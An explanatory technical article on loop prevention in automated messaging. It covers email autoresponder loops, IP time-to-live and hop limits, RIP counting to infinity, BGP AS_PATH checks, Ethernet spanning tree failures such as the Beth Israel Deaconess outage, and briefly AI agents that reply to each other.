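# Hop limits, time-to-live fields and loop prevention in automated messaging

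## How messages come to circulate without end

A message loop arises when automated systems keep forwarding or answering messages and nothing stops them. Email users encountered the problem early, mostly through out-of-office notices, and engineers have since dealt with it in Internet routing, call signalling, web delivery networks and software built on AI models. The best-known remedy is the hop limit, which older Internet standards call "time to live". It caps the number of times systems may pass a message on. A hop limit does not stop every kind of loop, so there are several other remedies.

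The simplest loop occurs when two people's automatic absence notices answer each other. Spain's *How to kill your e-mail 'loopy' behavior* describes a case at the Medical University of South Carolina. At the end of a Friday, an employee set up a rule that answered all incoming mail with an absence notice, then sent out a message saying that he was leaving. One recipient had already set up a similar rule. The recipient's program replied to the message, the employee's program replied to that reply, and by Monday morning the mail system had logged thousands of messages between the two computers. To get the system working again, staff had to delete most of the mail in both inboxes and most of the mail waiting in the department's queue. The university's email administrator counted about half a dozen such incidents in three months.

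Both programs worked correctly. Each had one instruction, to answer every message that arrived, including the other's notices. An engineer who tested either program alone would have found nothing wrong. Such loops were known long before most people had email. In *Mail security*, Withington (1983) repeated a story, which he marked as hearsay with a "supposedly", about two professors on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, whose sabbatical notices answered each other until the whole network slowed to a halt.

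### Messages, forwarders and responders

A message here is any unit of data that one system sends to another, such as an email, a web request, or a packet, the small block in which data crosses the Internet. Most messages begin with a header. *Glossary* (Malkin, 1996) describes the header, for both packets and email, as the part that precedes the content and holds details such as the source or originator. Loop protection mostly uses the header, because systems along the way read and alter it.

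A forwarder receives a message meant for somebody else and passes it on. The Internet's standard forwarder is the router, which *Internet Protocol, Version 6 (IPv6) Specification* (Deering and Hinden, 2017) defines as a node that forwards packets not explicitly addressed to itself. Mail servers and mailing lists do similar work for email. A message makes one hop each time a forwarder handles it.

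A responder writes a new message. Moore (2004) defines it in the Internet standards document *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* as a process that automatically responds to messages "under some well-defined set of conditions". The vacation program is the classic example, and a help desk that acknowledges every complaint is another. In *Tools in the war on mail loops*, an account of the design behind the mail package qmail, Bernstein (1997) uses the term "automailer" for both forwarders and responders, and warns that any mistake can cause a loop in a network full of them.

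An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as sending messages or calling other software, over many steps. An agent that answers an inbox is an automatic responder in Moore's sense, because his class of "Personal Responder" includes a program that analyses and classifies the mail sent to one address and replies according to the result. Two such agents can keep replying to each other, just as two vacation programs can. A check for repeated text can miss the loop, because a language model may word every reply differently.

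### Three patterns

In a forwarding loop, the same message travels round a circle of systems. *Delivered-To Email Header Field*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops Internet standards, gives a minimal example. Mailing lists A and B are members of each other, so anything sent to one goes to the other and comes back. Two routers can also form a loop when each lists the other as the next step towards the same third machine. Nobody composes a new message in a forwarding loop, so a note that a forwarder adds to the header on the first lap should still be there on the second, which helps with prevention.

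A reply loop consists of new messages, each of which triggers the next. The two vacation programs formed one, and Oracle's *Email Loop Detection*, a manual page for customer-service software, describes a similar loop. The software writes to a customer who is away and receives an out-of-office notice. It treats the notice as a new enquiry and sends a receipt, which triggers another notice. Each message has a new header and need not contain any record of the earlier ones, so a hop limit that starts afresh with each message never runs out.

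Fan-out means that one incoming message causes several outgoing ones. Every mailing list does this harmlessly, but fan-out inside a loop makes the number of messages grow with each round. Moore uses the programmers' term "sorcerer's apprentice mode" for a bug in which receiving one message causes a system to send several, each of which triggers the same bug when it arrives. The name comes from Goethe's poem by way of the film *Fantasia*, according to *sorcerer's apprentice mode*, an entry in a dictionary of programmers' slang.

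In *mail loops*, Evermann (2001) reported a live case from a server running Mailman, a program that manages mailing lists. A user had sent the server a request and left on holiday. When Mailman replied, the user's copy of Outlook returned two vacation notices instead of the usual one. Mailman could not interpret either as a command, so it answered each with an error message. Outlook replied to these with four notices, and the traffic kept doubling.

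Real incidents often mix the patterns. In August 2022 somebody at RIPE, the European forum of network operators, switched on an out-of-office responder that created a loop without a second responder. The program replied to a mailing list, the list distributed the reply to its members, and the program answered its own reply when it came back (González Berdasco, 2022, *Autoresponders*). The responder generated the new messages, and the list acted as a forwarder that returned them. One RIPE list received 477 copies.

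### What can stop a message

Methods for stopping loops differ mainly in where they keep the information they need. The message itself carries a hop limit, path record or origin marker. An individual system keeps its own memory of past replies and its own rate limits, while whoever keeps the account tracks a budget. A network laid out without loops needs no such information in the message.

A hop limit is a number in a message's header that each forwarder lowers by one. In the packet format that Deering and Hinden specify, the field has eight bits, so the limit can start no higher than 255, and a router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. No router has to remember the packet or know the rest of its route. A single router in a forwarding loop can keep the packet from circulating forever by lowering and checking the number, provided that no other router raises it.

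Email gets the same result by counting up. O'Reilly's *MaxHopCount*, a reference page for the mail program sendmail, explains that the program counts the lines that earlier machines added to the header and compares the total with a maximum. The message carries only the record of its hops, and each server sets its own limit. A limit that is too low can reject legitimate mail. The reference page shows an error message with a maximum of 17, but Bernstein knew of legitimate messages that took as many as 20 hops, and he reported a limit of 100 in one of his programs. He still called hop counting "a weapon of last resort", because a loop can do enormous damage before the limit stops it. If a user has three accounts and each forwards to the other two, a limit of 50 hops lets one message produce more than a thousand trillion bounces, or notices of failed delivery.

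A path record, which is a list inside the message of the systems that have handled it, catches the same loop much sooner. In qmail, every forwarder and mailing list adds its own address in a Delivered-To field and does not send the message on if that exact address is already in the header. This requires each participant to have a distinct name and the others to leave the list intact. It also works better the more systems take part. For the three accounts, Bernstein worked out that the message bounces just a few times if at least two of the three hosts keep the record. If only one does, the other two go on looping between themselves and the sender receives a few hundred bounces.

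Reply loops call for a different kind of information. The easiest to supply is an origin marker, a field that identifies a message as written by a machine. A responder adds the marker to every message it writes and doesn't answer messages that already have one. The marker doesn't need to carry over from one message to the next, since each new reply gets its own. It works only if the receiving program checks for it. Microsoft Learn's *mitigating mail loops when using auto reply in exchange 2010* describes a header field that prevents automatic replies from Microsoft's Exchange mail servers and a more widely used label for other servers, but cautions that some responders may disregard both. The RIPE responder similarly replied to mail from a mailing list even though the list had correctly labelled it as list traffic.

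A responder with reply memory records whom or what it has already answered and does not answer again, which requires no cooperation from the other side. In *Automatic mail answerers*, Gross (1985) pointed readers to the "vacation" program in 4.2BSD Unix, which kept such a record, and quoted a correspondent who had praised the same feature in another mail system. If two vacation programs answer each other, the exchange ends as long as one of them has a memory. Deciding what counts as a repeat is difficult. Oracle's software deletes an email as a duplicate if it matches an earlier one in mailbox, address, subject, send date and body. This test would miss a newly written out-of-office notice with a later send date, and Oracle combines the test with two other detection methods.

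A rate limit caps the number of messages that a system accepts or sends in a given period. The system needs only a counter and a clock, and does not have to recognise the loop. In the discussion that followed Evermann's report, Bob, in *mail loops*, proposed a maximum number of messages in a set number of minutes, which administrators would adjust to each list's normal traffic. He guessed that this could be 90% effective. Responders with long delays would stay under the limit, but he was content to leave those to the administrators, since a slow loop would not produce a thousand messages before somebody looked.

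A budget limits the total money, time or computation used by everything that one request sets off. It suits fan-out better than a hop limit does, because it restricts the total across all branches rather than the length of each one. However, some system has to keep a running total that every branch counts against, which is easy inside one program and much harder when the branches run at different companies.

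The remaining option is to connect the systems so that no loop exists. This usually requires someone who can see the whole network, but sometimes a rule that each machine applies on its own is enough. In Bernstein's design, a mail server passes a message only to a machine closer to the recipient, with distance calculated largely from the recipient domain's published list of mail servers. The distance is a whole number that falls with every hop and cannot drop below zero, so the message can never return to a server it has left. This guarantee ends on delivery. If the recipient's account forwards the message to a new address, the distance is recalculated for the new destination, and qmail then uses the path record.

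A network's layout can also fail in ways its designers did not plan for. Autonet, an experimental network at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was arranged as a tree. A message for all machines went up to the root and then down every branch, and machines accepted only messages coming down, so each should have received it at most once. But storms of repeated messages occasionally brought the network down, as LibreTexts' *War Stories* recounts. Analysis of the software found no possible cause, and a hardware expert eventually found one.

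### What to ask of each case

These arrangements can be compared by what the system counts, who writes the number or mark, who checks it, and what happens when the limit is reached.

The sender of an IPv6 packet sets its hop limit, and each router that forwards the packet lowers the limit and discards the packet when the limit reaches zero. Each router is therefore an enforcement point, a system that checks a limit and can stop the message. With reply memory, the same program writes and checks the record, so its owner does not depend on anyone else's software. With an origin marker, one program writes the marker and another, often at a different organisation, checks it, and the first program cannot make the second obey the marker. Bernstein acknowledged that other hosts can subvert any method of preventing mail loops.

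When a message exceeds sendmail's maximum hop count, the program returns it to the sender with an error, whereas a router would simply drop it. The error helps a sender who wants to know why a message never arrived, but it is also another automatic message, and it may go to another automatic responder. Bernstein's package limits the chain of messages that can result. If an ordinary message can't be delivered, the package may send a bounce, and if the bounce can't be delivered, it may notify the local postmaster, the person in charge of the mail system. If that notice also fails, the package sends nothing further.

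## The time-to-live counter in Internet packets

The hop limit in Internet packets began as a timer. *Internet Protocol* (Postel, 1981) defined version 4 of the protocol (IPv4) and gave every packet an eight-bit Time to Live field, which the sender set in seconds. Each machine that processed the packet subtracted the time it had taken and destroyed the packet if the number reached zero. Postel called the field a "self destruct time limit". He wanted the network to discard undeliverable packets and to limit how long any packet could survive.

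Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *3.2.1.7 Time-to-Live*, which reproduces part of the standard for Internet hosts, gives the time-to-live field two functions. It ends routing loops, and it limits the life of TCP segments, the pieces in which the Internet's main transport protocol sends data. Without that limit, a receiver could mistake a very late segment for part of a newer exchange.

### From seconds to hops

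Postel's standard also told each machine to subtract at least one, even if it had held the packet for less than a second. Routers nearly always took less than a second, so one became the usual amount. At first, programmers applied the rule inconsistently. Natalie (1985), in *Time to live values for IP networks*, complained that the standard left unclear what counted as a machine or module. His own gateways (the term then for routers) subtracted one when a packet came in and another when it went out, and some older Unix code subtracted five each time. A packet with the same starting value could therefore travel much further through one set of machines than through another.

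A later standard for routers, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *5.3.1 Time to Live (TTL)*, still gave the unit as seconds but described the field as "effectively a hop count limit". When Deering and Hinden specified IPv6, the newer version of the protocol, they renamed the field Hop Limit and dropped the requirement to measure time, which they said very few IPv4 systems, if any, had ever enforced. Time spent in a queue therefore does not reduce an IPv6 packet's counter, so a protocol that needs old packets to disappear has to detect and discard them itself.

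In both IPv4 and IPv6, each router now subtracts one from the counter. A router that discards a packet because the counter has reached zero normally sends a Time Exceeded error message to the source address in the packet. A router accepts packets addressed to itself whatever the counter's value. A packet that starts at 64 can therefore pass through 63 routers and still arrive, but a 64th would discard it.

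A diagnostic program called traceroute also uses these error messages to find a packet's route. It sends packets with counters starting at 1, then 2, then 3. Each packet expires one router further along than the last, so the error messages list the routers in order. If the same routers keep reappearing in the list, the packets are in a loop.

### Two routers and a packet that starts at 64

*Amplification through IPv6 routing loops* (Koch, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2025), a talk to network operators, described how a common loop arises. A provider assigns a large block of addresses to a customer, who uses only two small parts of it. The provider's router sends traffic for the whole block to the customer's router, which has routes for the two parts in use and a default route that sends everything else back to the provider. A packet for an address outside those parts therefore passes back and forth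 between the two routers.

Suppose the sender is next to the provider's router and starts the packet at 64. The provider's router lowers the number to 63 and sends the packet across the link. The customer's router lowers it to 62 and sends the packet back. On its 63rd crossing, the packet carries the number 1. The customer's router lowers this to zero, discards the packet and sends the error. By then the packet has crossed the link 32 times towards the customer and 31 times back. A correctly configured customer router would have discarded it after one crossing. Each router between the sender and the loop reduces the number of crossings by one.

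If outsiders send a steady 10 megabits per second to unused addresses, the link carries 320 megabits per second in one direction and 310 in the other. The extra load comes from the same packets crossing the link repeatedly. Tom Beecher, in a mailing-list exchange quoted by Lyamin (2016), in *[Tier1 ISP]: Vulnerable to a new DDoS amplification attack*, examined a supposed new attack of this kind and concluded that the same packets were simply "hanging around longer". Hengartner, Moon and colleagues, in *Detection and Analysis of Routing Loops in Packet Traces*, studied traffic from a large provider's backbone and noted that loops also delay packets that share the link without being caught in the loop.

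The counter removes the packet but does not change either routing table, so the next packet for the same address makes the same 63 crossings. *Hidden Treasures* (2019) reports 167,000 distinct loops in 13,900 networks, found by tracing routes that had returned Time Exceeded errors during Internet-wide scans in the last week of August 2018. Most of the loops that were traced again two weeks later were still there. The error goes to the sender, who usually has no control over either router. To end the loop in the example, the customer has to add a "null route", an instruction to discard traffic for any unused part of the block.

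### Loops on the live Internet

Researchers find loops by sending packets to addresses that probably nobody uses. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, used this method to test devices at the edge of provider networks, mostly home routers and similar gateways. They sent a packet with a hop limit of 32. If a Time Exceeded error came back, they sent the packet again with a limit of 34, and counted a second error as a loop. In a two-router loop, the two extra hops take the packet around the loop once more. A loop-free route of more than 34 hops would also produce both errors, but the researchers cite evidence that 99% of Internet paths have fewer than 32 hops, and they repeated the probes.

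Xie and colleagues found 4.5 million devices involved in loops, or 1.6% of the 281.9 million devices they discovered in 73 countries and regions. About three quarters of the looping devices were in China. In 15 address blocks that an earlier study had covered in 2021, the share of devices in loops fell from 11.04% to 1.43%, which Xie and colleagues attribute largely to repairs. The fall in the percentage exaggerates the improvement. The number of looping devices in those blocks fell by about 40%, from 5.8 million to 3.5 million. The number of devices found more than quadrupled, and nearly all the growth came from the Indian mobile provider Bharti Airtel, which has hardly any loops. Without Airtel, the share falls from about 19% to about 9%, which is still a large drop, though the newer scan covered only one sample range in each block.

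*Scanning the IPv6 Internet Using Subnet-Router Anycast Probing* (Koch, Hiesgen and colleagues, 2025) counted blocks of addresses instead of devices. The researchers divided the announced IPv6 address space into blocks that share their first 48 bits, known as /48 subnets, and sent a test message to each of about 11 billion. About 141 million blocks triggered a loop, and these traced back to just over 40,000 router addresses. Most of those routers had a single misconfigured block, but a few had more than a million each. The researchers wrote to 5,340 network operators, and by May 2025 the operators of 263 networks had removed 7.7 million loops. According to a talk by Koch and colleagues, the total still rose to 162 million in April 2025. Two hosting companies had added about 20 million looping blocks since the first scan.

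*Make this one change to prevent IPv6 routing loops in your network* (2026), from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports 419 million looping /64 subnets and 7.1 million affected router addresses. The 419 million does not show growth from the 162 million, because it counts smaller blocks, and one /48 contains 65,536 /64s. The estimates consistently show that loops are common and that a small number of networks account for a large share of them.

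IPv4 seems to have fewer routing loops than IPv6. Maier (2021) judged 31.2% of the observed IPv6 Internet open to disruption through routing loops, compared with 9.6% of the observed IPv4 Internet. Koch and colleagues suggest in their talk that one reason is that IPv6 customers receive much larger address blocks and are more likely to leave part of them unused.

### When a loop multiplies traffic

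The counter gives much weaker protection against loops that create new packets. Koch and colleagues found that one test message could trigger more than 250,000 errors from the same router because of a software bug, which the manufacturer, Juniper, confirmed. An affected router duplicates a looping test message, then duplicates the copies on later laps. Eighteen doublings turn one packet into 262,144. Every copy has a counter and eventually expires, but each one that expires can trigger its own Time Exceeded error. But the great majority of the routers that multiplied messages sent fewer than ten errors for each, and according to the talk, the factors above 250,000 came from eight routers at one German provider.

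Nosyk, Korczyński and Duda (2022), in *Routing Loops as Mega Amplifiers for DNS-Based DDoS Attacks*, found larger effects in IPv4. They sent a query to each of 3 billion addresses using DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Queries to 15,909 of the addresses, in 1,742 networks, set off repeated responses, as many as 46.7 million to a single query. The team traced the routes to the worst cases and located 115 loops. In two years of older scan data, they found a single query that had produced 655 million responses, all sent to one machine. An attacker can direct the responses at someone else by forging the query's source address.

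Numbers this large cannot come from one packet with a working counter. Even if the counter starts at 255, the packet makes at most 254 crossings, and a device that answered it on every crossing would send only a few hundred responses. Either some machine in the loop was not lowering the counter, or something kept producing new packets with fresh counters. Nosyk and colleagues suggest that a possible cause is middleboxes (devices such as firewalls that inspect or alter passing traffic) in networks that also have loops.

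### Choosing the starting value

The sender has to choose a number without knowing the length of the route. If the number is too low, packets can't reach some real destinations, and a router along the way sends back errors. Packets that enter a loop stay there longer if the number is too high. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *4.2.2.9 Time to Live*, another part of the router standard, recommends about twice the longest path on the Internet, to leave room for growth. When the standard appeared, messages that crossed the United States often passed through 15 to 20 routers. It therefore says that the default should be above 40, and notes that 64 was common.

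In the two-router example, the choice has these effects:

| Starting value | Crossings of the link | Stray traffic that fills a link of 1,000 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 31 | about 63 megabits per second |
| 64 | 63 | about 31 megabits per second |
| 255 | 254 | about 8 megabits per second |

Bruns (2020) came across two-router loops while probing German broadband networks, and pointed out in *Network Reconnaissance in IPv6-based Residential Broadband Networks* that an attacker would naturally choose a starting value of 255. A low default therefore limits accidents more than attacks. It matters most where a router duplicates packets, because each extra lap of the loop can then multiply the copies. Koch and colleagues advise others who scan the Internet to set the value no higher than necessary, and consider 64 enough in most cases. Xie and colleagues went down to 32, which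 is reasonable for a survey that can tolerate missing a few distant machines. It would be a poor default for ordinary traffic, since by their figure about one path in a hundred is at least that long.

### How far a receiver can trust the number

The scheme needs little cooperation, since a router that fails to lower the counter only delays the end of a loop. The main protection against tampering is that a router's owner gains nothing by raising the counter, as the owner's own links would carry the extra traffic. The IPv4 header checksum catches only accidental damage, because every router recomputes it after lowering the counter and could do the same after raising it. IPv6 has no header checksum. The counter does not protect against reply loops, such as those between servers that answer each other's error messages.

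Engineers have also used the counter to judge where a packet came from. Routers that exchange routing information are usually direct neighbours, and an attacker elsewhere can try to overload one of them with packets that carry its neighbour's address. *The Generalized TTL Security Mechanism (GTSM)* (Gill, Heasley and colleagues, 2007) describes a defence in which both neighbours send their packets with the counter set to 255. If a packet that appears to belong to their session arrives with a lower number, the receiver classes it as dangerous and may drop it.

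This works only because 255 is the highest number that fits in the field. If the neighbours had agreed on 64, an attacker ten routers away could send a packet starting at 74 and it would arrive at 64. To arrive at 255 from the same distance, the packet would have to start at 265. Lower readings are much less informative. A packet that arrives at 60 may have started at 64 and passed through four routers, or an adjacent machine may have sent it with 60 in the field.

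Even a reading of 255 is reliable only if the routers in between lower the counter correctly, which Gill and colleagues assume they do. They accept that a compromised neighbour defeats the check. Tunnels can defeat it as well. A tunnel carries one packet inside another, and the routers along the way lower only the outer packet's counter, so the inner packet can emerge far from its origin still marked 255. The check also does nothing against an attacker on the same link as the legitimate neighbour. Gill and colleagues therefore present it as a low-overhead filter against floods of forged packets and say that it does not replace authentication.

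## How routing protocols suppress loops

A hop limit removes packets from a loop but does not change the routing tables that cause it. Most routers fill in much of their tables by exchanging messages under a routing protocol, and out-of-date messages can create a loop. Designers of routing protocols therefore try to prevent loops, or at least to clear them quickly.

### Distances reported by neighbours

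In distance-vector routing, each router regularly sends its neighbours a list of destinations, with its own distance to each one. The classic example is the Routing Information Protocol (RIP), which suits small and medium-sized networks. Malkin (1998), in *RIP Version 2*, defines the best distance D from router i to destination j as

D(i, j) = the smallest value of d(i, k) + D(k, j),

where k stands for each neighbour of i in turn, and d(i, k) is the cost of reaching that neighbour, normally 1. The router adds this cost to every distance that a neighbour reports and picks the smallest total.

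A RIP router stores one route for each destination, recording the distance and the neighbour that reported it. It switches to another neighbour if that neighbour reports a shorter distance. It also accepts any new distance from the neighbour it already uses, even a longer one, because otherwise distances could only fall. Routers send their lists of distances every 30 seconds. If a neighbour is silent for 180 seconds, the router stops using the routes it learned from that neighbour.

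A router learns from these messages how many steps a neighbour needs to reach a destination, but not which machines those steps pass through.

### Counting to infinity

Suppose routers A, B and C are connected in a line, and network N is connected to C. RIP gives a directly connected network a distance of 1, so B's distance to N is 2 and A's is 3. The link between B and C then breaks. B marks N as unreachable, but before B sends its next list, A's regular list arrives and gives a distance of 3 to N. Nothing in the list shows that A's route runs through B, so B adds 1 and records a route to N through A with a distance of 4.

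B's next list raises A's distance to 5, because A uses B's route and has to accept the change. A's next list then raises B's distance to 6. In each round of the table below, A sends its list before B does.

| | A's distance to N | B's distance to N | C's distance to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 3, through B | 2, through C | 1, direct |
| B notices the failure | 3, through B | unreachable | 1, direct |
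| Round 1 | 5, through B | 4, through A | 1, direct |
| Round 2 | 7, through B | 6, through A | 1, direct |
| Round 3 | 9, through B | 8, through A | 1, direct |
| Round 4 | 11, through B | 10, through A | 1, direct |
| Round 5 | 13, through B | 12, through A | 1, direct |
| Round 6 | 15, through B | 14, through A | 1, direct |
| Round 7 | unreachable | unreachable | 1, direct |

Engineers call this "counting to infinity". At 30 seconds a round, it takes three and a half minutes, plus a 180-second wait if B notices the failure only because C has gone silent. Throughout the count, A sends packets for N to B and B sends them back, so each packet loops until its time-to-live counter runs out.

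The count ends at 16 because RIP treats that distance as infinity, meaning the destination is unreachable. If infinity were 256, the same two routers would need 127 rounds, or more than an hour. Malkin explains that infinity has to be larger than any real route but should be no larger than necessary. RIP's designers chose 16 because they thought the protocol was unlikely to be practical in networks with paths longer than 15 hops. The ceiling is in effect a hop limit on routing information, since each router that passes on a distance raises it, and routers stop using the route once the distance reaches 16.

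RIP's distance limit of 15 also prevents it from reaching networks further away, even when every link works. A manual from the router manufacturer Nokia describes how a new route that arrives with a distance of 15 is raised to 16 on entry and so becomes unreachable. Routes reach the limit in fewer hops when administrators assign a higher distance to a slow link to discourage its use.

Counting can also delay the switch to a working backup route. In Malkin's example, three routers lose their usual link to a destination, but one of them has a spare link that counts as a distance of 10. They don't use it at first because their outdated routes through one another appear shorter. The false distances rise one step at a time until the real route, with a total distance of 11, is the shortest.

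### Split horizon and its limits

A simple remedy for the two-router count is split horizon, in which a router does not report a route to the neighbour it learned that route from. In the line of three, A would no longer report its route to N to B, so B would have no route to adopt and would report N as unreachable in its next list to A.

With poisoned reverse, A includes the route to B but gives its distance as 16. This is safer than omitting the route because, if two routers already point at each other, the report of 16 breaks the loop at once. Omitting the route leaves the false routes in place until they time out. However, poisoned reverse makes messages longer. Malkin describes a campus where a router in each building connects to a shared backbone. Each router announces only its own building's networks under plain split horizon, but poisoned reverse also requires it to list every route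 it learned from the backbone, marked unreachable. RIP routers must use split horizon and should normally use poisoned reverse, though an administrator may turn poisoned reverse off.

Neither version prevents loops among three routers. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to each other, and N again connects to C. A and B both reach N through C at a distance of 2. C then loses its connection to N and reports a distance of 16 to both, but the network drops the message to B.

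1. A removes its route. B still has its old one and offers N to A at a distance of 2. Split horizon allows this, because B learned the route from C. A records 3, through B.
2. A offers N to C at 3, which split horizon also allows, because A learned the route from B. C records 4, through A.
3. C offers N to B at 4. B already uses C's route, so it has to accept the longer distance and records 5.
4. B offers N to A at 5, and A records 6.

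Each lap around the triangle adds 3 to every distance, until the distances at all three routers reach 16. Split horizon does not stop this because it only prevents a router from sending a report straight back to the router that supplied it, and in the triangle every report goes on to the third router.

Triggered updates shorten the time in which this can happen. A router that changes a distance sends an update almost immediately, without waiting for the next regular list, which goes out every 30 seconds. Neighbours that route through it change their own entries and send updates in turn, while neighbours with another route ignore it. The updates therefore spread back along exactly the paths that depended on the failed link. Malkin notes that counting to infinity would be impossible if nothing else happened in the meantime. But regular lists continue to go out, and one from a router that has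 not yet received the update can restore the dead route. RIP also makes routers wait a random one to five seconds between triggered updates, because a burst of them can overload a slow network.

A hold-down timer deals with those late lists. After a router learns that a destination is unreachable, it rejects new routes there for perhaps two update rounds, according to LibreTexts' *Distance Vector Slow Convergence Problem*. In the triangle, A would ignore B's outdated route. C keeps reporting the loss for 120 seconds, so B would very probably receive the report before A began accepting new routes again. However, the timer delays valid new routes for just as long. It is not part of the RIP standard. The documentation of INET, a library of network simulation models, describes it as a manufacturers' extension commonly associated with Cisco.

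### The path record between networks

The Internet consists of many separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each with its own number. They exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), and each route carries a list of these numbers called the AS_PATH. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) describes how networks use the list to prevent loops. A network that announces a route to another network adds its own number to the front of the list. The receiving network scans the whole list and excludes the route if its own number is already there. The 2026 draft revision of the same title, by Rekhter, Li and colleagues, still describes the list as information that networks can use to remove loops.

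If A, B and C in the triangle were three networks using BGP, the false route would stop at the second step. B would offer A the path "B, C", and A would offer C the path "A, B, C". C would find its own number in that path and reject the route. A and B might keep sending packets towards C until they learned of the failure, but C, having no route for them, would discard them. The check works for a loop of any size and needs no ceiling such as 16.

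BGP routers also use the list of network numbers to choose between routes that are otherwise equally preferred, taking the one with the fewest numbers. A network may therefore add its own number several times to make a route look longer and steer traffic elsewhere. The repetition doesn't affect the loop check, because other networks look only for their own numbers.

Operators sometimes switch the check off. If a company's offices share one number but connect through an outside provider, they may have to accept routes that already contain that number in order to learn each other's routes. Rekhter and colleagues leave such configurations outside the standard and warn that using these routes could cause a loop. In Bernat's *Crafting endless AS paths in BGP*, features that weaken the check let a route circulate between two parts of a divided network, so the same two numbers appear in the list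 repeatedly. BGP limits the length of the message that carries the list but sets no separate limit for the list. On one Cisco operating system, the BGP software crashed well before the message reached its limit.

A network can also add other networks' numbers to a route. In a mailing-list exchange of the North American Network Operators Group, NANOG (2003), one participant had found paths that seemed to contain loops, although tests almost never found packets actually going in circles. Another replied that many of these entries were deliberate. Operators could add any number, and they could keep a particular provider from using a route by adding that provider's number, because the provider's own loop check would then reject the route.

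Attackers use the same technique. The IETF draft proposal *Enhanced AS-Loop Detection* (2026) describes forged lists that make a route look as if it had passed through a legitimate network, or that cause a chosen network to reject it. A system for verifying the lists exists but needs wide adoption to work well. The draft suggests that networks meanwhile keep and examine routes that fail the loop check instead of silently discarding them. An operator who finds their network's number in a route it never announced has good reason to suspect forgery.

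### Ethernet without a hop limit

Ethernet, the usual technology for wired networks inside buildings, sends data in frames, which have source and destination addresses but no hop limit. Perlman and Eastlake, of Intel Labs and Huawei, explain that Ethernet's designers meant it for a single link, where nothing would forward the frames. Engineers later joined links with forwarders called bridges, now usually called switches. A bridge could not add a hop counter because Ethernet had a strict maximum frame size and the bridge had to pass on every frame unchanged.

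A bridge learns where machines are by noting the physical port on which frames from each address arrive. If it doesn't know where a destination is, it sends the frame out of every port except the one it came in on. This works well when there is only one path between any two machines, but a forwarding loop can be disastrous. For example, if three bridges each connect the same two links, a frame for an unknown destination on the first link is copied to the second by all three. Each copy reaches the other two bridges, which send it back, so there are now 6 copies on the first link, then 12 on the second, then 24 on the first. The copies keep multiplying because the frames have no hop limit.

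Bridges use the spanning tree protocol to remove loops from the network before they forward data. They exchange control messages, select one bridge as the root of a tree, and put surplus ports on standby until only one active path remains between any two points. Engineers can still install spare links, which come into use if an active one fails.

The spanning tree wastes capacity because it leaves some links unused. *TRILL* (Touch and Perlman, 2009) gives the example of a ring of N machines. The protocol disables one link, so traffic between the two machines at its ends has to travel N − 1 hops the other way. In a ring of ten, that is nine hops instead of one, whereas a routing protocol would never need more than five hops between any two machines.

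The more serious weakness is that a bridge forwards by default when it lacks information. It keeps a port on standby only while it receives messages from a better-placed neighbour on the same link. If the bridge is so busy that it misses enough of these messages, it treats the neighbour as gone and starts forwarding. This can create a loop, and the looping frames add to the load that caused the mistake. Perlman and Eastlake call the situation "extremely dangerous without a hop count".

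### The Beth Israel Deaconess outage

On 13 November 2002, the network of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston slowed drastically. *Computer Crash* (Kilbridge, 2003), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports that a researcher had accidentally flooded the network while sharing data with colleagues. Specialists from Cisco, the hospital's supplier, partly restored it, but it slowed down again, and the hospital shut it down and went back to paper. The outage lasted four days. Staff carried test results and records by hand, and many interns had never written an order on paper before.

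Kilbridge traces the failure to traffic-directing software that had to handle more data and a more complicated network than its specifications allowed. Two weeks after the outage began, John Halamka, the hospital's chief information officer, explained the details in an email, which shyam reproduced in *Fw*, a message to a network standards mailing list. Parts of the network were 10 hops from the root of the spanning tree, but the protocol's default settings allow at most seven hops between any two bridges.

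The limit exists because the control messages, unlike the data, carry a counter. Each bridge raises a message's age when passing it on, and discards any message whose age exceeds a maximum. In a network that is too large, distant bridges may therefore not receive the information they need to keep their spare ports closed. The limit applies to the control messages. An ordinary frame can cross any number of bridges, although Berinato's *All Systems Down*, a day-by-day account for *CIO* magazine, describes the data as losing its way at the eighth hop.

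Berinato reports that staff first made matters worse by switching off parts of the network to find the source of the traffic. The remaining switches had to recalculate the tree, which took so much of their computing power that they stopped forwarding data. That evening the staff identified a spanning tree loop and cut redundant links. The network seemed to recover, but only because few people were using it at night. On Thursday, Cisco's team found that the network for medical images was the part 10 hops away, and decided to put a router between it and the rest. On Saturday, staff learned of two more areas eight hops out. Halamka declared the network back to normal at noon on Monday.

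Kilbridge mentions only the overload, while Berinato describes data circling in a loop from the first day. Halamka (2008), in *The CareGroup Network Outage*, blames a design that let a flood in one part of the network reach every other part, and says that configuration changes he approved added to the traffic. Most likely, the oversized layout had left the spanning tree fragile and the flood of data then destabilised it. The routers helped in either case, because a spanning tree does not extend across a router.

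### What each method has to know

Robert Love, an engineer who was helping to write another network standard, had asked Halamka for the explanation. Love wrote to his colleagues that he would have understood if the network had refused to carry traffic beyond seven hops, but that the collapse of the whole system was a very undesirable outcome. A hop limit that is too low makes distant machines unreachable but lets other traffic continue, whereas a spanning tree failure can also stop traffic unrelated to the faulty link.

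A hop limit requires only a rough estimate of the longest route's length, but preventing a loop requires current information about where routes lead. Split horizon uses only the name of the neighbour that supplied a route, so it prevents loops between two routers but not among three. BGP needs a list of every network along the route and relies on those networks to record it correctly. Spanning tree requires every bridge to keep receiving control messages, even when the network is overloaded.

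Engineers eventually gave Ethernet both a hop count and routing that avoids loops. The IETF's *Routing Bridges (RBridges)* (2011) specifies TRILL, a system in which bridges called RBridges wrap each frame in an extra header with a hop count. The count has six bits, so it can start no higher than 63. Each RBridge also tells all the others which neighbours it has, so each can build a complete map of the network and calculate routes without loops. After a link fails, the maps may differ briefly and a loop can form. The RBridges then discard the circling frames when their hop counts run out, while updating their maps.

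## Automatic email replies

Each mail server that handles an email adds a "Received" line to the top of the message's header. In an example from IETF's *SMTP* (2025), a draft revision of the main standard for sending email, the sender's server cannot reach the recipient's server and hands the message to a backup. The backup adds a line with the sending server's name, its own name and the time, then delivers the message. Sendmail and other programs count these lines and reject a message that has made too many hops.

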